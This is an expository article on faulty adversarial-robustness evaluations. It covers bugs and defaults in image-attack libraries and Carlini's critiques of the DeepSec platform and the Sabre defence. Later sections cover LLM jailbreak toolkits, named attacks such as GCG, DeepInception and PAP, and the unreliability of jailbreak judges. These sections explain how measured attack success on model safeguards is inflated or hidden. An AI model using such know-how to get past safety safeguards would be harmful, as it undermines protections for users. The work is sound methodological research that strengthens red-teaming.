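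Step size may be one cause. PGD in Torchattacks moves each pixel by 2/255 per step by default, whatever the budget. If the budget is 1/255, every step with a nonzero gradient pushes the pixel to one edge of its permitted range, so the attack cannot test the values in between. The default suits the usual budget of 8/255 much better.

### Large gaps from default settings

The 65-point gap between ART and the original code concerns APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The attack had an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total change across all pixel values. Cinà and colleagues read the code and found that ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. The extra starts used up the passes before the attack could try smaller budgets.

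A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Dividing 2,000 passes among ten budgets gives each budget 200. If ART uses 200 passes for each of its five starts, it needs 1,000 passes per budget and reaches the limit after two budgets. But without a limit on passes, five starts should make the attack stronger, so a researcher who ran ART at one fixed budget would not necessarily get a weak result.

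The restarts may not explain the whole gap either. ART's version averaged 1,176 passes per image, well short of 2,000. With an ℓ2 budget on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, it scored 95.8%, close to the original's 97.9%. The paper's tables also label the original ℓ1 attack "APGD-ℓ1", a later variant designed for ℓ1 budgets, but label ART's version "APGD". Part of the gap may therefore come from a difference between algorithms. Rerunning ART's version with one start would help settle this.

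APGD showed another large gap on ImageNet, this time between the original code and AdvLib.

| Budget type | Original code | AdvLib |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 36.2% | 95.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 39.1% | 97.0% |

The original version uses cross-entropy loss by default, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct class. If the model is almost certain of its answer, this loss can become so flat that the gradient vanishes. AdvLib's version defaults to the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which compares the model's raw scores for different classes. Cinà and colleagues observed this difference in the code but did not isolate its effect, and the two versions performed about equally well on CIFAR-10 with these types of budget.

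Tests by Pintor and colleagues suggest that neither cross-entropy nor DLR is a safe default loss for APGD. Against defensive distillation, APGD left robust accuracy at 99% with cross-entropy but reduced it to 0% with DLR. Against the defence called "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", it reduced robust accuracy to 3% with cross-entropy but left it at 68% with DLR. A researcher who used only one loss could have concluded that one of these defences worked.

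It helps to separate defaults from bugs. Maintainers can fix the last-image bug for everyone, because no one who measures robustness benefits from losing an adversarial example. But they cannot choose a loss, number of restarts or number of steps that suits every model. Torchattacks, for example, runs APGD for ten steps by default, which may be enough for a quick check but too few for a published defence. Researchers have to choose these settings for each model and report them.

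### Extra passes, crashes and an attack that did nothing

Some code reaches the right gradient by a wasteful route. FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) both use the gradient of the difference between two class scores, a and b. Since

$$\nabla(a-b)=\nabla a-\nabla b,$$

a program can subtract the scores first and make one backward pass, or make two backward passes and subtract the gradients. Cinà and colleagues found implementations of both attacks that do the latter. A step then takes three passes instead of two, so 2,000 passes allow only 666 steps instead of 1,000.

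ART's CW attack, for example, averaged 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes on the undefended CIFAR-10 model with an ℓ2 budget and scored 84.8%. Foolbox's version used 780 of each and scored 95.8%. Other differences in the code may have contributed, but the extra backward passes left ART fewer of its allowed passes for the search. Without a limit on passes, the extra ones would mainly have slowed the attack.

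The team also describes three crashes:

- The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, stops if it fails to find such a starting image for every picture in the batch.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks can fail on a batch when a label equals the number of classes. With ten classes numbered from 0 to 9, the program looks for a class 10 that does not exist.
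- Foolbox's FMN attack can crash during projection with an ℓ0 budget, which limits how many values may change.

These are clearly bugs, but a researcher would notice them. The failure of APGD in Torchattacks was harder to notice because the program finished and reported a success rate. In batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, it made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, presumably from images that the model already misclassified. With one image at a time and an ℓ∞ budget, the same attack had a success rate of 98.5%. The fault could lie in the library or in how it works with AttackBench's wrapper.

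This failure is not visible in the optimality score. An attack that finds no new adversarial examples should score 0% under the published formula, but this one scored 66.2% in the table for the undefended model with an ℓ2 budget. Perhaps the software that calculated the scores handles failures differently from the formula. Until someone explains the discrepancy, readers have reason to be cautious about the scores of attacks with low success rates.

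The success rate is a better sign of a problem here. AttackBench reports it with no limit on the size of the change, so an attack that works should reach nearly 100%. Foolbox's Brendel-Bethge attack averages 38% for ℓ1 budgets on CIFAR-10, so it also looks suspicious.

### Faults that every implementation shares

Comparing libraries, like comparing CPU and GPU results, misses any fault that they all share. All four libraries that Pintor and colleagues examined returned the last image on the attack's path, so four matching PGD results would have been falsely reassuring. The team could detect the fault because it compared the returned image with the others on the same path, which does not require a correct library.

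AttackBench's optimality score has the same limitation, because it compares each attack with the best results from the implementations tested. If all of them miss an easy adversarial example, that image appears harder to attack than it is. A score of 98% therefore means that an attack is close to those best results, which may still be far from the smallest change that would work.

Libraries that seem separate can also run the same code. SecML-Torch can run PGD through Foolbox, AdvLib or its own implementation, as its *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd* shows. Someone who compares SecML-Torch with Foolbox may therefore be comparing Foolbox with itself. SecML-Torch's tools for recording an attack's path work only with its own implementation, so the choice of implementation also affects whether users can check for silent successes. Even attacks that share no code may depend on PyTorch for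 their gradients, and a PyTorch bug could weaken them all.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* recommends auditing an attack's implementation before relying on it. The paper itself wrongly attributes the 90.9% for APGD to AdvLib. AdvLib's scores on the five CIFAR-10 models average about 81%, and the earlier paper attributes the higher figure to the original code.

One useful audit is to attack a model for which the exact answer is known. Suppose a classifier computes 2x₁ − x₂ from two inputs and changes its answer when the result falls below zero. If the result is 0.3, lowering x₁ by 0.1 and raising x₂ by 0.1 brings it to exactly zero, and no smaller ℓ∞ change can do so. An attack with a budget of 0.12 should therefore succeed. If a library mistakenly halves the budget to 0.06, the attack will fail, which reveals the bug even if every other library has it too.

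Such a simple model would not reveal the last-image fault. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so PGD keeps moving in one direction and should not leave a successful region. Pintor and colleagues saw this with a linear detector of malicious Android apps, which triggered none of the six indicators. An audit also needs a model with a jagged loss, such as k-winners-take-all, and a record of every image on the attack's path.

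## Errors found by reading the code of published defences

A study's own code can contain mistakes even when the attack library it uses has none. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, found such mistakes in the code for two papers from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading computer security conference. One paper presented DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, and the other presented Sabre, a defence whose robust accuracy fell to 0% when he corrected one line of code.

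### DeepSec's attacks and adversarial training

Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) built *DEEPSEC* to test existing attacks and defences in a uniform way. Its project page, NESA's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defences, which the team reimplemented in PyTorch.

Carlini (2019) examined four of the attacks and one defence in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* and found at least one significant flaw in each. CleverHans already had correct open-source versions of all five, but Ling and colleagues neither used them nor compared their own results with them. CleverHans supported only TensorFlow at the time, which may be why they wrote their own versions.

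The simplest of the four attacks is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of the full permitted size:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y))$$

Ling and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Carlini reran their code and also attacked their network with his own implementation.

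| Source of the figure | FGSM success rate |
|---|---|
| Published paper | 30.4% |
| The paper's own code, average of 16 runs | 32.7% |
| Carlini's implementation on the same network | 66% |

The 16 runs had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so the published figure is well within their spread, while 66% is almost five standard deviations above their average. Someone who only re-ran the code would have confirmed a success rate less than half the correct one.

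The spread in the results suggested an error, because FGSM makes no random choices and should give almost the same result every time on the same network and images. The critique does not identify the cause. One possible cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and that programmers sometimes forget to disable for testing.

An unfinished draft by Carlini describes a more careful version of the test. He copied the weights of the DeepSec network into TensorFlow and checked that the copy gave the same answers, with the same confidence, on every training and test image. CleverHans's FGSM fooled the copy on 61% of the images. He then gave those altered images to the original PyTorch network, and 61% fooled it too, which rules out a copying error. The comparison revealed a fault in DeepSec's code, but at that stage he could not explain what it was.

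Reading was more useful for the defence, the PGD-based adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Carlini found three departures from the original method:

- DeepSec trained on a mixture of altered and unaltered images, although the original method uses only altered ones.
- Its network was much smaller than the method requires.
- It trained for 20 epochs instead of 83.

Contrary to earlier studies, Ling and colleagues concluded that a weaker form of adversarial training worked better than this one. Carlini suggests that the three departures may be responsible, but he does not report retraining the network to check. These errors would make a defence look worse than it is, the opposite of the faulty FGSM's effect.

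The evidence for the other three attacks is less detailed. JSMA, which makes large changes to a few pixels, succeeded 76% of the time in DeepSec and 95% of the time with CleverHans. PGD and BIM, a similar attack, reached 82.4% and 75.6%, although earlier work had reported 100%. Different networks could explain part of a gap between two papers' results, so these last comparisons are weaker evidence than the FGSM test.

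Some of DeepSec's conclusions would have been unsound even if its code had been correct. Ling and colleagues created adversarial examples for an undefended network and then tried the same images on the defended ones, so the attacks never adapted to the defences. They also kept only the images that had fooled the undefended network, which distorted comparisons between attacks. Against PGD-based adversarial training, for example, an attack called LLC appeared to succeed 39% of the time and its stronger, iterative version, ILLC, only 16.3% of the time. But LLC's rate comes from 134 images and ILLC's from 1,000, so LLC succeeded about 52 times and ILLC 163 times.

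Ling and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. An undated note in their repository reads "All codes have been re-constructed for better readability and adaptability", but it mentions neither the critique nor any bug fixes. The project's ecosyste.ms directory entry, *DEEPSEC*, dates the last change to May 21, 2019, a few days after the critique appeared. The project page still offers "Version 0.0" and invites bug reports. Users would have to inspect the FGSM code to find out whether the team fixed it.

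The critique influenced *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020), which cites DeepSec's incorrect implementations and describes using the original authors' code and trained models to avoid such errors. This prevents mistakes in rewriting a defence but keeps any mistakes in the original code, as Sabre later showed.

### Impossible figures in the Sabre paper

In *Sabre*, Diallo and Patras (2024) proposed filtering adversarial noise out of an image before passing it to a classifier. They compared this defence with adversarial training and with an undefended network.

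The blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) points out two results that should have made the reviewers suspicious. The first was an accuracy of more than 60% on MNIST with a budget of 0.5, meaning that an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square by setting all its pixels to 0.5. The classifier then cannot tell the digits apart, and whichever digit it guesses is right for only about a tenth of the images. No defence can therefore do much better than 10%.

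The second was that Sabre scored 83% without an attack and 94% under attack. Diallo and Patras replied that their defence removes noise, which improves accuracy. Carlini answered that an "attack" that returned every picture unchanged would leave accuracy at 83%, making it stronger than the attack in the paper. Robust accuracy is accuracy under the worst outcome within the budget, and the unchanged picture is always within it, so the true robust accuracy in that test could not have been higher than 83%.

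Both results suggested gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. A weak attack can produce the same results on an ordinary model, so Carlini read the code.

### A wrapper in the wrong place

Some operations have no useful gradient. Rounding is one, since a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output the same. Attackers get past such an operation with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs it normally in the forward pass but replaces it with something simpler in the backward pass, usually a function that returns its input unchanged.

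Sabre's evaluation code applied an unnecessary BPDA wrapper to its noise filter. The wrapper replaced a usable gradient with one that misled the attack.

A picture with two pixels shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the filter replaces both pixels with their average, and the classifier is right as long as three times the first filtered pixel minus the second is greater than 1. Since the filtered pixels are equal, this score is simply x₁ + x₂:

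$$3\cdot\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}-\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}=x_1+x_2$$

The correct gradient is (1, 1), so an attacker should lower both pixels. If the pixels start at 0.6 and 0.5 and the budget is 0.1 per pixel, the score drops from 1.1 to 0.9 and the attack succeeds. With the wrapper, the program ignores the filter in the backward pass and computes a gradient of (3, −1). The attacker therefore lowers the first pixel to 0.5 and raises the second to 0.6. The score stays at 1.1 because the filter averages the two pixels, so the changes cancel.

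Sabre's real filter is more complicated, but correcting the attack was just as simple. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) removed the wrapper and left the rest of Diallo and Patras's attack unchanged, which reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

The wrapper was in the file that defines the defended model, so anyone who loaded the model and ran PGD from Foolbox or ART would have received the same misleading gradients. Agreement between the two libraries would not have been reassuring. An attack that does not use gradients might have exposed the problem.

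### The revised versions of Sabre

When Carlini reported the bug, Diallo and Patras answered that their first code release had been incomplete. They supplied a new version with a rounding step that the paper had not described. They considered the step too minor to describe in a conference paper. Carlini objected that if the defence fails without the step, the paper should have described it, and if the step is unnecessary, its absence cannot explain why his attack worked.

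The new code chooses the number of decimal places from the perturbation budget:

$$\text{places}=\max\big(\min(-\lfloor\log_{10}(1.25\,\varepsilon)\rfloor-1,\;1),\;0\big)$$

With the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, this gives zero decimal places, so each value becomes 0 or 1. If the program rounds the pixels of a digit this way, it offers real protection, because an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, but rounding returns it to 0.

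With a budget of 8/255, the formula gives one decimal place, which is much less helpful for colour photographs. A pixel at 0.34 rounds to 0.3, but an attacker who raises it by 0.02 makes it round to 0.4. Rounding turns the 0.02 change into a change of 0.1, about three times the budget. If pixel values were spread evenly, the attacker could push about 63% of them across a rounding boundary within the budget.

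The second bug was the reverse of the first, because the revised evaluation did not use BPDA for rounding, which needs it. The code called a function named "diff_round", which suggests a smoothed form of rounding that lets gradients through, but those gradients evidently did not help the attack much. Carlini added a wrapper to that line and broke the defence again.

Diallo and Patras then replied that the rounding needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini says that he emailed them six times over six weeks without receiving code or a description of the change, and that an appeal to the conference's program chairs did not help. He published his findings on May 6, 2024, two weeks before the conference.

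They sent new code later that month. It changed about 300 lines, again without an explanation in the paper, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line. He added this third break to his own paper, which he last revised on July 1, 2024.

Most of what outsiders know about this exchange comes from Carlini. Diallo and Patras do not appear to have published a correction or a separate response. The technical findings depend much less on his account, because other researchers can make the same one-line changes, run the attack and check that the altered pictures stay within the budget. Even if the published figures came from a more complete private version of the code, more than 60% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 would still be impossible.

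### Reproducing a faulty number exactly

If a BPDA wrapper is misplaced, everyone who re-runs the code with the same seed gets the same wrong robust accuracy, as they would with a faulty library version pinned in the artifact. A closer match with the paper makes the result look more trustworthy, and reviewers who check only that the code runs and gives the published numbers would pass the artifact.

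Reading the code can explain why a number is wrong and reveal that a program does something the paper doesn't describe. The draft critique of DeepSec lists several such differences. For one attack, the DeepSec paper gives a budget of 0.05, but the instructions with the code suggest 0.1. For another, the code makes five rounds of adjustments, while the original version of the attack makes ten, and the paper doesn't mention how many rounds it uses. Re-running the code with the supplied settings would not reveal these differences, because the program would use its own values regardless of what was in the paper.

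Incorrect code can also look reasonable. BPDA is a standard precaution, and a reader who saw it in Sabre might have taken it as a sign of a careful evaluation. The convincing evidence came from changing the line and running the attack again. This took much less computation than retraining a network, which wasn't needed because the bug affected only the attack.

The finite-difference check used on library functions would have caught Sabre's first bug. In the two-pixel example, raising the second pixel slightly raises the score, but the program's gradient implies that the score will fall. The same check would not flag ordinary rounding, because the true gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. That gradient is correct but useless to an attacker, so the check could miss a bug like Sabre's second one.

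Correcting Sabre's model file changes the results of only one defence. Errors in DeepSec could have had a wider effect, because it was a testing platform for other researchers to use. Carlini advised against using it to evaluate defences until someone had confirmed that its remaining attacks and defences were correct.

### Why these cases give no error rate

Carlini found flaws in all five of the DeepSec implementations he examined. If he had drawn the five at random from a large collection, this would be strong evidence of widespread errors. Even if 55% of the collection were faulty, the chance of five faults in a row would be only

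$$0.55^5\approx 0.05.$$

But he did not choose them at random. DeepSec's published success rates were suspiciously low for well-known attacks, and he started with the simplest one. The platform has 24 other attacks and defences, and the draft warns readers not to assume the defences he left out are sound or faulty.

Sabre is an even less typical case, because its published figures were mathematically impossible. Carlini also criticises a paper from the previous year's S&P in which attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time with a budget of 2.5, although a budget of 1 is enough to replace any picture with any other. Two such papers in two years is embarrassing for the conference, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many defence papers it accepted. Carlini's count of more than 30 broken defences doesn't give a rate either. A defence can also fail because its inventors tested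 it with a weak attack, even if the code has no bugs.

The rate of coding errors could be lower than these cases suggest, because researchers seldom publish a report on code that they read and found correct. It could also be higher, because less obvious bugs may go unnoticed. A bug that raised Sabre's robust accuracy by three points would have produced no impossible figures, and probably nobody would have opened the file. Estimating the rate would require examining the code of papers chosen at random.

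## Bugs in toolkits that test language models against jailbreaks

A jailbreak test needs more software than an attack on an image classifier. The toolkit turns text into tokens, arranges them in the format the model expects, generates an answer and passes it to a judge. A fault at any of these steps can change the attack success rate. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolkit of the same name, describes three faults in existing software: wrong chat templates or end-of-turn tokens, test inputs that no typed text could produce, and answers that change when the model processes prompts in batches instead of one at a time. Some of these faults overstate attack success and others understate it. Disagreement between judges can affect the measured rate even more, and fixing the toolkit does not remove it.

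### Tokens and chat templates

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens and continues it, so software uses control tokens to mark the parts of a conversation. For example, one control token may open the user's turn and another may open the model's. The chat template is the rule for placing these tokens.

Chat templates differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* compares two models that started from the same base model. One uses a marker before and after each user message, while the other uses a label for the speaker. According to the page, such models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

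It is easy to make small mistakes when formatting a prompt. If a program leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. If the template already includes a special token and the tokenizer adds it again, the token appears twice in the model's input. The program may still run with either mistake, and the judge will still score the output.

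Some chat templates insert the current date, so the same script can send a model different input on different days. AdversariaLLM deals with this by saving the complete token sequence at every step of a test.

### Small settings and an invisible token

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues measured how much such details matter. They ran GCG, a widely used automated attack, on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 test requests, changing one part of the setup at a time. Their reference setup used a strict filter for invalid inputs and the template recommended by Meta, the model's developer.

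| Change from the reference setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default template | 85% |
| Looser filter from nanoGCG, a popular GCG program | 78% |
| Characters outside the basic English set allowed | 73% |
| Model weights stored in 8 bits instead of 16 | 71% |
| No system message (the instructions placed before a conversation) | 47% |

Each percentage point is one request. If each row came from a separate sample of 100 requests, the standard error of the difference between 77% and 85% would be about 5.5 points, so the template's effect could be chance. The 30-point drop without a system message is much too large to be chance. Not every row describes a bug, since researchers may have good reasons to use 8-bit weights, but readers need to know the settings to compare two papers' results.

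A clearer fault appeared with Llama 2, which begins every answer with a whitespace token. One version of the test code ignored this token, so the answer it expected did not match the one the model would naturally give. GCG succeeded on 63% of requests with this version and on 91% with the corrected one. Reading the model's answers would not reveal the fault, because the token disappears when software converts them to text.

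AdversariaLLM's corrections to tokenization, which include fixes to whitespace handling and end-of-turn tokens, raised attack success rates by up to 28% on some models. The paper's chart shows the GCG attack on Llama 2, where the earlier experiment found a gap of exactly 28 percentage points. The 28% therefore probably means percentage points, and the whitespace fault may account for much of the increase. The model, the requests and the attack were the same before and after the corrections.

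### Inputs that nobody could type

Chatbot users can enter only text, which the service turns into tokens. Some automated attacks choose tokens directly, so they can find sequences that no text would produce. Success with such a sequence is little evidence of what a user could do.

The problem arises because several token sequences can spell the same text. Suppose a program has the harmless message "Plant the sun" and adds "flower seeds" directly after it. A tokenizer that knows the word "sunflower" gives different results for the pieces and the whole:

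| Method | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Tokenize the two pieces separately | Plant / the / sun / flower / seeds |
| Tokenize the whole text | Plant / the / sunflower / seeds |

Both rows spell "Plant the sunflower seeds", but only the second is what the model would receive from someone who typed it.

Older toolkits check for this by converting only the added part to text and back, so they miss merges where that part joins the rest of the conversation. In the example, "flower seeds" becomes "flower" and "seeds" again and passes the check. AdversariaLLM instead tokenizes the whole conversation and compares the result with the sequence under test. The same effect causes problems in reinforcement learning, where vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes mismatches between the tokens a model generated and the tokens used to train it.

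AdversariaLLM compared its filter with nanoGCG's on 3,000 GCG runs containing 750,000 candidate inputs. Its filter rejected 56.4% of candidates and nanoGCG's rejected 54.7%, a difference that the paper rounds to 2%. That is about 13,000 extra rejections, or four per run. They occurred in 94% of the runs, and in some cases AdversariaLLM's filter removed up to 15% of the candidates that existing filters had accepted.

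The 94% counts runs in which the new filter rejected something extra, whether or not the outcome changed. In the test on Llama 3.1 8B, the looser filter raised the success rate by only one request in 100.

This bug overstates attack success because the toolkit counts inputs that could not occur in practice. The whitespace bug understates it, so a jailbreak result from an unchecked toolkit could be wrong in either direction.

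### Batched answers

The prompts in a batch have different lengths, so the software has to pad the shorter ones or handle the differences in some other way. If the model always picks the most probable next token, each prompt should get the same answer in a batch as it does alone, except for some differences that rounding can cause. AdversariaLLM reports much larger differences with Hugging Face's standard generation function and several popular models.

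The team wrote its own function and counted how many tokens matched the single-prompt answer before the first difference.

| Model | Standard function | AdversariaLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 23.1 | 41.0 |
| Zephyr 7B R2D2 | 0.5 | 110.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | 54.5 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 23.7 | 30.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.3 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 52.9 |

R2D2 is a model trained to resist GCG. With the standard function, its batched answers typically went wrong at the first token, so batched tests were a poor measure of this defence. Phi-3 got worse with the new function. The paper reports an overall improvement of 2.12 times, although its averages of 22.1 and 55.6 tokens imply about 2.5.

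For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper also reports that batched output matched the 256-token reference 71% of the time, compared with 19% for the standard function. This seems inconsistent with the table, which gives an average match of 53 tokens. If 71% of the answers matched for all 256 tokens, the average would be at least 0.71 × 256, or about 182 tokens. Perhaps many answers were shorter, or the two figures come from different tests. Both figures show a large improvement for this model.

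The paper does not report how much the batching fault changed attack success rates. The effect could be small, since a judge should treat a refusal the same way however the model words it. The fault could have raised or lowered the rates.

### Reimplementing 30 published attacks

These tests show what particular faults can do, but not how closely a new implementation usually matches a published result. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They used AI agents to write new implementations of 30 attacks, 22 with the help of the original code and eight from the attack's paper alone. They then tested each one under conditions as close as possible to the published ones.

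On average, the new success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published rates. That sounds like near-perfect agreement, but large gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. Individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high: 14 attacks did better than published, 14 did worse and two matched. The average gap, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. (Three of the gaps in the paper's table don't match the success rates beside them, and correcting these gives 5.9.)

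Fang and colleagues gave six of the worst cases a second implementation pass, in which another agent looked for differences from the paper and the original code. Five of the six attacks improved, and the average shortfall fell from 16.2 points to 7.6. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from the implementations. Small differences in message format, default settings or the handling of failed calls can lower a success rate.

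However, the procedure biased the results upward. An attack got a second pass only if its success rate was more than 10 points below the published rate, and the team kept the new version only if it succeeded at least as often as the old one. An attack that came out 20 points too high did not get a second pass, though a bug could have caused that gap too. Without the second pass, the average for all 30 attacks would have been roughly 1.5 to 2 points below the published rates.

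Access to the original code also helped. For five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% when the agents had only the paper and 86.3% when they also had the code. The gain ranged from about 5 points to almost 49. The team chose several of these attacks because they had shown large gains, so the average gain is probably higher than usual. With the code, the average success rate was 9.3 points above the published average of 77.0%.

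Some of the gaps may be unrelated to the attack code. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge when the original judge was unavailable or impractical, including for three papers that had used human judges. They also note that commercial models can behave differently from one run to the next.

### When the code works and the judges disagree

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences between judges. They ran eight attacks on three models with 50 requests per model, or 150 cases per attack, and scored the answers with three judges. The first counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, with scoring instructions from an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT.

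| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less widely spoken languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The attack in the first row ranked first with two judges and last with the third. This can happen even when the code has no bugs. The team read the 50 answers selected from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contained no refusal, so the first judge counted them as successes, as its rule required, even though they didn't help with the request.

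The judges also differ in more than strictness. The classifier scored the first attack far higher than the language model did, but gave DeepInception no successes.

Researchers can separate the two kinds of error by changing one thing at a time. If two judges score the same saved answers differently, the template, tokenizer and batching cannot be the cause. If one judge scores answers from two toolkits differently, the cause is more likely to be the toolkits or chance. Nguyen and colleagues state that all three judges worked from the same set of answers. But when an attack produced several answers to a request, a separate program selected which one the classifier saw, and that selection may explain part of the classifier's disagreement.

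A judge is also software and can have bugs of its own. The StrongREJECT instructions ask for two ratings from 1 to 5, s for how specific an answer is and c for how convincing it is. If the answer is not a refusal, the combined score is

$$z=\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

and Nguyen and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a success. An answer with two ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails. If a programmer forgot the rescaling and divided the sum by 10, the same answer would score 0.6 and pass. This is a realistic risk, because an earlier account of the study left out the rescaling step, and the team acknowledges that the code still needs checking.

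JudgeZoo, the companion package to *AdversariaLLM*, should reduce such mistakes. It contains tested versions of 13 published judges and warns users when their settings differ from the original ones. This makes it easier to apply a judge consistently, but doesn't correct inaccuracies in the judge itself.

### More answers, more false alarms

A judge's errors matter more when an attack gets many attempts. Researchers often count a request as a success if any of the answers to it passes. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent. With 50 harmless answers to a request, the chance of at least one false success is

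$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39.5\%.$$

Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests 100 times each, without any attack. The reported success rate was 100% when measured with refusal phrases, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the language model. One team member read the answers informally and estimated the rate at about 42%. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text with a few relevant words.

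### Checking judges against people

When judges disagree, at least one of them differs from the standard a researcher has in mind, but identifying which one requires answers labelled by people. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four judges on 596 such answers. It reports precision, the share of flagged answers that were harmful, and recall, the share of harmful answers the judge flagged. A purpose-built classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general language models had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

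Suppose 300 of 600 answers are harmful, so the true success rate is 50%, and these figures still apply. The classifier would flag about 350 answers, including 292 harmful ones, for a measured success rate of 58%. The judge with the lowest recall would flag about 20 answers, including 18 harmful ones, for a measured success rate of 3%.

The errors can also favour one model over another. Beyer and colleagues looked at a published comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reading some of the numbers off a chart. An automated judge found that o1 resisted 87.5% of the requests and Claude 78.9%, a highly significant difference. When people checked the answers, the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

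*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges made many errors even on answers generated with AdversariaLLM's corrected versions of the attacks. People labelled 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437, or 22%. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. For some types of request, the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong, so a majority vote would not have helped.

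The sample contains an unusual number of difficult cases. The researchers left out every answer that the first judge considered safe, which removed most of the obvious refusals, and one of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request. These figures therefore don't show that judges are usually no better than chance. But the difficult cases determine whether an attack appears to work. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

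That correction accounts for false alarms but not missed successes. In the example with 600 answers, it would lower the classifier's count from 350 to 292, close to the true 300, but it would also lower the low-recall judge's count from 20 to 18. Correcting for both kinds of error also requires dividing by recall, and to measure recall, people must label some of the answers that the judge marked safe.

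## Results that change when only the batch or the seed changes

An inference engine can answer the same prompt differently depending on which other prompts share its batch. The difference usually starts as a rounding error rather than a bug, but it matters in a jailbreak test if the model refuses in one run and complies in the next. In tests so far, batching changed very few refusals, while the random sampling that chatbots normally use changed many more.

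### How other prompts affect an answer

A language model gives every candidate for the next token a score, called a logit. With the temperature set to 0, the engine always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should get the same answer each time. Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

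The batch size changed from one request to the next. When a batch is large, each GPU core can calculate whole sums by itself. When it is small, there may be too few sums to keep every core busy, so the library splits each sum between several cores and adds the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Thinking Machines points out that the same batches would give the same answers, but users cannot control which other requests are in the batch.

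A tiny numerical change can change the generated text if two tokens are almost tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step. This reversed the order of two tokens, and the texts differed from then on because each new token depends on the earlier ones. A change of 0.125 is the smallest possible for numbers of this size in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use.

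The prompt in that example ran alone, yet an attention routine in cuDNN gave different results when the team repeated the run. The differences disappeared when they switched the routine off. Thinking Machines had described the forward pass as repeatable for a fixed batch, but evidently this isn't true of every kernel. A researcher who gets two different answers therefore can't assume that the batch caused the difference.

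How much a benchmark score varies depends on the benchmark's size and the length of the answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested models at temperature 0 with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or fewer than three questions, on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit calculations, the figures fell to 0 and 0.12 points.

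Individual answers can also change while the average stays steady. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, using the SGLang inference engine. The text changed for 790 problems and the final answer for 33, yet accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

### Batch-invariant computation and its cost

Batch-invariant computation gives a request the same output, down to the last bit, whatever else is in the batch. If F(x, B) is the output for request x in batch B, then

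$$F(x,B)=F(x,B')\quad\text{for any two batches }B\text{ and }B'.$$

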